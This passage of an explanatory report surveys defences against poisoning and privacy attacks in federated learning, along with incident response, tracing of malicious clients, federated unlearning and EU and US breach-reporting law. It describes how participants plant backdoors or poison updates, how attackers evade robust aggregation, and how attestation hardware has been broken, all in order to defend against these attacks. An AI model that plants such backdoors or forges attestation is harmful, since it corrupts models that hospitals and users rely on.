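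Comparing encrypted numbers is possible but slow. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A normal sorting program takes different steps depending on which number is larger. On encrypted data, those steps would reveal something about the numbers, so the program must do the same work whatever their values and allow for the worst case at every comparison. Taking a median of unencrypted numbers is easy, but with encrypted updates a server would have to repeat this slower process for each of a model's millions of parameters. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) argues that defences that need readable updates contradict the purpose of private federated learning.

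Researchers have proposed several ways around the conflict.

| Approach | Who can read an individual update | What the check establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a size limit | Only the client | The update is no larger than allowed | More work and messages for clients |
| Filtering of encrypted updates | Nobody, if the servers do not all collude | The update resembles others | Several independent servers or heavy computation |
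| Public proof of filtering | The server | The server applied the agreed filter | Minutes of computation, no privacy from the server |
| Trusted hardware | An approved program | Whatever the program tests | Trust in the chip |

### Proofs that an update is within bounds

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can use one to show that its hidden update respects a size limit. It first sends a commitment, which fixes a number without disclosing it. A common kind has the form

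$$c = m\,G + o\,H$$

where $m$ is the number, $o$ is a random secret, and $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards. The random $o$ hides $m$, and the client cannot later claim that $c$ stood for a different number. Adding several clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, which suits secure aggregation.

*RoFL* (2021) describes a system in which each client proves that every number it has committed to lies in an allowed range. The server can limit an update's largest entry or its length. For the update (0.6, 0.8), the largest entry is 0.8 and the length is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. To prove that the length is within the limit, the client must also commit to the squares, 0.36 and 0.64, and prove facts about them, which adds considerable computation and communication.

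Limiting the largest entry in an update takes less computation than limiting the update's length, but it is a looser constraint. In a model with a million parameters, a limit of 0.01 on each entry still allows an update of length 10. Researchers often prefer to limit the length because an honest client may need to change a few parameters a lot and most of them hardly at all.

Some early systems of this kind, including RoFL, stop the whole aggregation when they detect a cheating client, so a single client can easily deny service by sending an invalid proof. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a protocol that removes such clients and still produces the sum. It needs three exchanges between the server and the clients, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system at 1,000 clients. Fewer exchanges matter for phones because the server has to wait for slow devices each time.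 But each client does about 1.6 times as much computation as in the earlier system.

Ma and colleagues' privacy guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server, so it does not cover a server that an intruder has taken over. In their tests, they assumed that at most 5% of clients are corrupt and at most 5% drop out. One corrupt hospital in a group of ten would exceed the limit on corrupt clients, though the protocol's designers chose these figures for large groups of devices.

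An attacker can also send any update within the limit and still produce a valid proof. If ten hospitals have equal weight and the maximum update length is 1, a malicious one can move the shared model by up to 0.1 per round in any direction. The rare-trigger backdoors of Wang and colleagues are still possible within that limit.

### Filtering encrypted updates

To catch a false update of normal size, the server has to compare it with others. Kasyap and colleagues do this with several servers and a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The clients multiply their updates by a shared random number that no server knows. The servers decrypt only the values they compute for the comparison, which the random number still disguises, and use them to decide which updates to keep.

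If the random number is 7, the five updates from the earlier example become 5.6, 7.0, 7.7, 10.5 and −693. Their order has not changed, so the servers can find the median client or reject the outlier without learning that their real values were 1.0 and −99. In this simplified version, the servers would still learn the ratios between clients' values.

The system can run Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust, and it is up to 100 times faster than Prio and ten times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also split trust between servers. It also lets clients verify the result. All of this depends on at least one server being honest. Ma and colleagues doubt that companies can meet this condition, because a company that runs all the servers itself rarely keeps them truly separate, and outside servers require extra engineering and add new risks. This objection fits the keyboard company well, but the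 hospitals are better placed, since three of them could each run one server.

Lu uses functional encryption, which lets a key holder compute one particular result from encrypted data, to avoid needing several servers. The server uses this to measure how closely each layer of a client's model aligns with the same layer of the shared model, groups the clients by these measurements, and removes the suspicious group. Lu assumes that the server follows the protocol, and considers only two basic attacks, swapped labels and random noise.

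*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) also audits encrypted updates. Its clients are household devices that jointly train an intrusion detection model, so poisoning could cause a standard security tool to miss attacks. The paper tests settings with up to 50% malicious clients and reports detection accuracy of up to 99.01%. According to its summary, the defence can detect adaptive attacks, but the threat model excludes sophisticated ones and assumes that malicious clients do not collude. Shaaban and colleagues' attack, which defeated a history-based defence, relied on such collusion.

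In Lesaignoux and colleagues' system, the server can read every update but must publicly prove that it filtered them correctly. Each client publishes commitments to its update. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches the group's, excludes those below a threshold, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of every step. This prevents a malicious server from secretly dropping an honest hospital or changing the result. Under several poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average. Creating and checking the proofs took minutes.

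The public record omits which clients the server excluded, and how many, because attackers could use that information to find the threshold. This secrecy also disadvantages honest outliers such as the children's hospital, which could verify that the server applied the rule correctly but could not learn from the record that the rule had rejected its update. The protocol also assumes that no more than half the clients are malicious, and it does not protect against gradient inversion by the server.

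### Trusted hardware and public verification

If a processor can hide data from its owner, a program running on it can examine readable updates without showing them to anyone. Google's Gboard team named outside verification of its privacy claims as a goal in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for such verification, and Daly and colleagues describe the version now in use.

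Before a phone uploads anything, it gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in trusted hardware, along with an access policy containing the training program that may use its data. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log, then encrypts its data and ties it to the policy. When a server later requests the decryption key, its processor produces a signed statement with a fingerprint of the software it is running, much as a phone does in device attestation. The key service releases the key only if the fingerprint matches the policy. Outsiders can read the program in the log and check how much noise it adds.

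The key service must also stop the operator from running the program repeatedly. If the operator trained on the same data 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging the results would cancel most of the noise. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The operator may restart it from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because restarting earlier would release a second noisy version of the model already released after round 200.

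The design also protects a real phone grouped with 999 fakes. That phone would have almost no protection if each phone added only its own small share of the noise. In Google's system, the approved program adds the full amount to the total, so the number of fakes makes no difference.

Google also gained accuracy and speed. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English-language model trained this way matched the existing model on typing speed and on how often users corrected its suggestions. The new model's privacy budget, a measure of total privacy loss, was a third as large, and training took three weeks instead of two months. One reason is that the program has all the uploads before it starts and can spread each phone's contributions evenly. In another comparison over 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of contributions from any device fell from eight to three.

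Under the same arrangement, the server's program computes the gradients, so an infected phone can supply false text but not an arbitrary update. The program could also run any robust aggregation rule, since it can read the data. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite an older system, SEAR, that uses trusted hardware in this way. Daly and colleagues' experiments measure device coverage, privacy and accuracy, not how well Google's system resists poisoning.

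Security now depends on the chip, and researchers have broken several. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit these processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can work out secrets by watching for repeated values. A full repair requires new hardware.

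*TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist physical attacks because an outsider cannot easily reach the machines. That helps the hospitals if they rent machines from a large cloud provider. It helps keyboard users less, because the system is meant to protect them from the operator, who may own the data centre. Eichner and colleagues left physical attacks out of their threat model, citing the sophistication required and the lack of a known remedy.

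*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, one generation of AMD server processors. The researchers extracted the secret seed behind the keys that sign attestation statements. An attacker with the seed could forge a statement that an approved, fully updated machine is running the approved program. Google's policies require a minimum firmware version, but a forged statement can list any version. The attack concerns one generation of chips, and Daly and colleagues name AMD's technology without specifying which generation Google uses.

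Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works or the people who run the platform are honest, so a broken chip alone would not expose anyone's typing. They propose later combining the hardware with secure multi-party computation. Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones may need graphics processors.

Eichner and colleagues suggest that institutions process everyone's data centrally in trusted hardware, which would be much simpler than training at each site. The hospitals would then send their encrypted scans to one place. If the hardware's protections failed, a thief could get the scans of all ten hospitals, which is what they adopted federated learning to prevent.

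### What operators use

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews covered machine learning in general and are now six years old.

The best recent evidence on federated learning covers products rather than their users. Of the 14 platforms from industry and universities that Chen and colleagues compared in 2026, 11 list no defence against poisoning, and seven list secure aggregation. Only IBM's platform and Flower list both secure aggregation and the poisoning defence Krum, and an operator cannot simply switch on the two together. Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption of poisoning defences to their complexity and the extra computing power and infrastructure they need.

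A list of features does not show which ones operators use. Google's entry in the comparison omits secure aggregation, although Google used it for Gboard, and NVIDIA FLARE is missing. Still, other reviews reach similar conclusions. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* credits FATE, a framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, with strong privacy for communications but finds that it lacks advanced security features. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) found that Flower's documentation covers encrypted connections, client authentication and secure aggregation, but that audit logging is available only as an enterprise feature. A hospital that uses the free version may have to build its own record of who sent what.

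Leaving out an elaborate defence can be reasonable, since a rule such as Krum may reduce accuracy more than an attack would. It is much harder to justify leaving out a size limit, which did not reduce accuracy in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

### NIST's guidance and MITRE ATLAS

Standards bodies have begun to cover attacks by participants. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025, lists model poisoning as a threat to availability, integrity and the supply chain, and discusses it mainly in the context of federated learning. According to the taxonomy, motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation rules by designing their updates around them, while limits on update size and differential privacy offer partial protection and usually reduce accuracy.

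The taxonomy's coverage of privacy fits federated learning less well. Its section on data reconstruction covers attacks on published statistics and finished models, not a server that reads a client's updates. The taxonomy is also voluntary, and it describes attacks and countermeasures but does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept.

Organisations that want a checklist usually turn to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt this catalogue to AI. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, but included no separate overlay for federated learning. A hospital could apply the parts on predictive AI to its own computers, but would still need rules for updates from the other nine hospitals.

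MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a real case that resembles poisoning by a participant. According to Vassilev and colleagues, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, and the samples caused classifiers to mislabel that family. Vassilev and colleagues also describe how spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and how users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. None of these systems used federated learning, but all learned from contributions the attackers were allowed to make.

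## Responding to an attack and deciding whether it must be reported

When prevention fails, security teams usually detect the attack, contain it, remove its cause and restore what it damaged. They may also have to report it to a regulator within days. Responding and reporting are both harder if the attack took place inside federated training.

### Incident response for a poisoned model

Suppose the keyboard company suffers three attacks. A thief copies its customer database, a botnet floods its website, and a group of infected phones plants a backdoor that makes the keyboard suggest a brand name after an ordinary phrase.

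| Step | Stolen database | Flood | Poisoned keyboard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | An odd login, a large transfer or a ransom note | A jump in traffic | Complaints about a suggestion, perhaps months later |
| Contain | Lock the stolen account, disconnect the server | Filter the traffic | Withdraw the model from a million phones |
| Remove | Delete the intruder's tools, fix the flaw | Nothing on the company's own systems | Exclude the infected phones, if anyone can identify them |
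| Recover | Restore a backup from before the break-in | Restart whatever failed | Return to a clean model or retrain |

The complaints show that the model is faulty, but not when the fault began. The engineers now know the phrase, so they can test it on every version the server saved. If training took 3,000 rounds and the server saved every tenth model, they have 300 versions to test. Suppose the brand name first appears in the output of the version from round 1,210. The version from round 1,200 may still not be clean, because the attackers could have been building up the backdoor for many rounds before it showed. It could also contain a second backdoor with an undiscovered phrase.

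If the company returns to round 1,200 anyway, it discards 1,800 rounds and up to 1.8 million updates, nearly all of them from honest phones. Repeating those rounds would take about 23 days at the pace of Google's Japanese-language model. The infected phones will plant the backdoor again unless the company keeps them out of the new rounds, but its server cannot address a particular phone.

The ten hospitals can contain the damage faster because each can stop using a shared model the same day. They would then have to decide whether radiologists should re-examine every scan the model had cleared.

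If the server kept no individual updates, investigators have only a list of participants and a series of shared models. To avoid a central archive that a thief might steal, the server could store only a hash of each update while each hospital keeps its own updates in full. After an attack, the hospitals would hand over their copies and the server would check them against the hashes. A hospital that had lost its copies would come under suspicion, even though the cause might be a disk failure.

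### Tracing the malicious clients

With stored updates, the server can work backwards from a single wrong answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe a method called FLForensics, which starts when somebody has found an input that triggers the attack. The server saves the shared model and the clients' updates in some rounds, and gives each client $i$ a score for how far it pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

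$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in T_i} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot u_i^t$$

Here $x$ is the misclassified input and $y$ is the wrong answer. $T_i$ contains the saved rounds in which the client took part, $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $u_i^t$ is the client's update, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so a client whose updates lower it gets a positive score.

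A high score does not prove that a clinic attacked the model. Suppose the model calls a tumour scan healthy because it has a bright square in the corner. An honest screening clinic with mostly healthy patients pushes the model towards "healthy" on all scans, including this one. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, using a scan without the square but with the same answer, "healthy". A clinic like this scores high on both scans, while an attacker scores high mainly on the one with the square.

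In a simplified model with two parameters, let the first control the response to the square and the second the general tendency to answer "healthy". The gradient is (−1, −1) for the scan with the square and (0, −1) for the scan without it. With one saved round and a learning rate of 1, the scores are:

| Client | Update | Score with square | Score without square | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hospital | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
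| Screening clinic | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cancer centre | (0, −0.3) | −0.3 | −0.3 | |

The server clears the cancer centre because its score is negative. For the other two, the server divides the sum of the second scores (0.6) by the sum of the first scores (1.2) and uses the result, 0.5, as a threshold. The compromised hospital falls below the threshold and the clinic does not. With more clients, the server first groups those with similar pairs of scores and then applies the threshold to each group.

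Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image collections and one of tweets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They found that it traced the attackers accurately, including those who had adapted to it. In one experiment, grouping clients by the ordinary distances between their scores mixed attackers with honest clients. When the researchers put both scores on the same scale, the groups separated, and the method correctly identified the malicious ones. FLForensics can also trace clients that poison only their data. FLDetector, an earlier method, looks for updates inconsistent from round to round, and Jia and colleagues point out that it cannot catch a client that follows the training program on false data.

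However, the threshold is an average of the suspects' own ratios, so at least one suspect always falls at or below it. The method will therefore label somebody an attacker even if engineers start from an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues adapt the method to check first whether a mistake came from an attack, and an operator should run that check before expelling anyone.

Storing updates is manageable when the participants are hospitals but harder when they are phones. With a 40-megabyte model and 1,000 phones per round, saving 100 rounds of updates takes 4 terabytes. Even with those updates saved, a score for a phone that took part once, months ago, may be of little use if the server cannot recognise the phone when it returns.

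### Federated unlearning

Once the server has identified the attacker, it can try to remove the attacker's influence while keeping the other clients' contributions. Federated unlearning aims to produce the model that training would have produced without a chosen client. Retraining from the start without that client achieves this exactly, but requires a full training run. Other methods reduce the computation by reusing stored updates, but the server cannot simply delete the attacker's updates and add up the rest.

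Suppose two honest hospitals and a malicious one have equal weight. As in the earlier example, the model is a single predicted length of stay, starting at 2 days with a learning rate of 0.5. The honest hospitals have average stays of 2 and 6 days, so they send 0 and +2 in round 1. The attacker sends +10, so the average update is +4 and the model rises to 6 days. In round 2, the honest hospitals send −2 and 0.

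| Method | After round 1 | Honest updates in round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the attacker, reuse stored updates | 3 | −2 and 0 | 2 |
| Retrain without the attacker | 3 | −0.5 and +1.5 | 3.5 |

Reusing the stored updates puts the model back at 2, although the honest average is 4. The −2 was one hospital's response to a model that the attacker had pushed up to 6, so it is the wrong update for a model at 3.

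The server can correct for this by estimating how each hospital's update depends on the model. One hospital's update fell from 0 to −2 as the model rose from 2 to 6, a drop of 0.5 for each day the model rose. At 3 days, that hospital would have sent −0.5. The same calculation gives +1.5 for the other hospital, and the model reaches 3.5, as it would with retraining. FedRecover, which Jia and colleagues cite as a way to avoid retraining from scratch, builds on this idea. The relationship isn't linear in a neural network, so the estimates become less accurate, and the server must occasionally request real updates from clients.

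In the test by Shaaban and colleagues described earlier, rebuilding the poisoned model took at most a twentieth of the computation that retraining would. That result depended on identifying the right clients. If the server mistakenly flags the children's hospital as an attacker, unlearning removes what the model learned about children.

### The GDPR's definition and deadline

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high,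 the controller must also tell the people affected.

The 72 hours start when a hospital becomes aware of the breach, so a report isn't late just because no one knows when the attack began. Completing the report is harder, because Article 33 requires the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible, and the hospital cannot count the scans that someone has reconstructed from its updates. The law allows it to send details later as it learns them.

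In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would extend the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk (Mondaq, *Europe's Digital Omnibus*). The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and kept both changes (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which was still pending on 24 November (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline and the current, lower threshold for reporting therefore remain in force.

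### When updates and models are personal data

The GDPR's breach rules apply only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A scan with a patient's name on it clearly qualifies, and a list of a million parameter changes might too.

The European Union's TechDispatch, written by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data-protection agency, warns operators not to assume that updates or models are anonymous. It recommends that they ask, when they first design the system, whether someone could extract information about an individual from what the devices exchange. It says reconstruction will probably work for only a fraction of the training data, which is too optimistic for fully connected networks. The document is a technical briefing, not the Supervisor's official policy.

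The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data from the model and the likelihood of a query revealing it must both be insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can reach may therefore need less testing to count as anonymous than one on a million phones.

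The opinion does not specifically address federated updates. However, anyone who holds an update and the shared model it started from can add the two to get the client's local model. Applying the same test to that local model seems reasonable, but this is an interpretation, not settled law.

The same data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced the identifying details with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not always personal for the recipient, because the coding may prevent the recipient from identifying anyone. But the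 Board also had a duty to tell people who would receive their data. The court assessed that duty from the Board's position when it collected the data, and at that time the Board knew who the people were.

The EDPB applied this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, called a processor, must judge whether the data is anonymous from the controller's position rather than its own. The company running the hospitals' server would probably be a processor, so it could not call the updates anonymous just because it has no patient list. A research institute that received the updates for its own purposes could make its own assessment.

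The draft also helps determine how well an attack must work for data to count as personal. Success against a single individual can be enough. But in one example, the EDPB concludes that nobody is identified when someone infers every employee's salary, gets one right, and cannot tell which. On that reasoning, an update is much more likely to count as personal data if an attack can confirm which reconstructed records are correct, as the one by Diana and colleagues does, than if it only produces a mixture of true and false rows.

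The draft also cautions operators against relying heavily on the argument that nobody would bother to attack, since motives are hard to prove and can change. It treats a contractual ban on reconstruction as a supplement to technical protection, not as equivalent to a legal prohibition. Because attacks improve, data that were anonymous when a hospital sent them can later become personal.

### Four attacks under the GDPR and NIS2

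The EU's NIS2 directive defines an incident more broadly, as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services provided through computer systems, whether or not personal data are involved. The directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including healthcare and cloud computing, so an app company may fall outside it. Organisations must report only significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later.

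The answers below are interpretations of the two laws, not settled law.

| Attack | Personal data breach? | Reportable under NIS2? |
|---|---|---|
| The server reconstructs a patient's scan | Probably, if an employee acted without permission | Only if the damage could be considerable |
| An outsider steals stored updates | Yes, if the updates are personal data | Possibly, depending on scale |
| A client plants a backdoor | Usually not | Probably, if patients could be harmed |
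| An attacker silently cuts off selected clients | Probably not | Rarely |

If an employee of the company running the server reconstructs an identifiable patient's scan, she has accessed personal data without authorisation. The company would have to tell the hospitals without undue delay, and the hospitals would have to assess the risk and probably notify the regulator. It is less clear whether these duties apply if the company itself ordered the reconstruction. The company would be breaking the GDPR by using the data for its own purposes, but that need not involve a failure of security. Either way, the incident compromises confidentiality under NIS2, though a single scan is unlikely to make it significant.

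If someone steals stored updates, the breach of security is obvious, and the dispute would be about whether the updates are personal data. The hospitals might argue that the thief cannot reconstruct anything from updates to a large image model after several local training steps. But they hold the original scans, and they would be judging their own duty as controllers, as the Board was in EDPS v SRB. The court has not decided whether the same approach governs breach reports. The practical course is to treat the updates as personal data and use the difficulty of reconstruction as evidence that the risk is low. If a better attack appears a year later, the hospitals should reassess. Under the EDPB's draft, controllers are already expected to do this when an incident makes people identifiable in previously anonymous data.

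**A planted backdoor.** A malicious phone that sends a false update changes the model without disclosing, losing or altering anyone's personal data. A model containing personal data is arguably personal data itself, which would make any unauthorised change to it a breach, but this change is unrelated to what the model reveals about anyone. An intruder who breaks into a hospital's systems and relabels patients' tumour scans as healthy does alter personal data, so that hospital has suffered a breach, although the other nine have not. If the intruder changed only copies used for training, the risk to those patients may be too low to require a report. Under NIS2, there is a strong case for reporting a diagnostic model that has been made to miss tumours, because it has lost its integrity and could injure people, but not for reporting a keyboard that has been made to suggest a brand name.

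**Clients cut off from training.** When an attacker blocks a hospital's updates, the hospital still has all its scans, so it has probably lost no personal data. The blocking compromises the availability of a service, which meets the first part of the NIS2 definition, but it will rarely be significant unless it causes serious disruption or makes a model in clinical use dangerous. It may also go unreported because the reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices it.

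### California's rule and the EU AI Act

California's breach law, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, covers the "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises personal information. Personal information generally means a name together with a sensitive detail such as a medical record, or a username together with a password. Planting a backdoor or cutting off clients would not be a breach, because the attacker acquires no data. Someone who steals updates does acquire data, but updates contain no readable names, and a scan reconstructed without a name would probably not count as personal information either. A password recovered from a keyboard update could count if the username was recovered with it. The server's employee received the updates lawfully, so a court would have to decide whether she "acquired" the scan by calculating it from them. These answers are also interpretations.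 HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, has a broader breach rule that also covers impermissible access, use and disclosure.

The EU AI Act treats poisoning as a design issue. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including those that manipulate the training data.

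The wording fits federated learning imperfectly. A hospital that sends a false update is an authorised participant, so it may not count as an "unauthorised third party". The Act also uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, not sending false updates. A regulator could still read the duty broadly, since the Act's list of attacks need not be exhaustive and an intruder at a member hospital is plainly unauthorised. The text does not rule out the narrow reading, but providers should not rely on it.

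These duties do not apply yet. The Council adopted a separate omnibus on AI on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It is now in force and has moved the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *EDRi : On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*. The December 2027 date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the August 2028 date covers AI in regulated products. The hospitals' diagnostic model would probably be a medical device and fall under the later date. An ordinary next-word keyboard is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not require its maker to defend it against poisoning.
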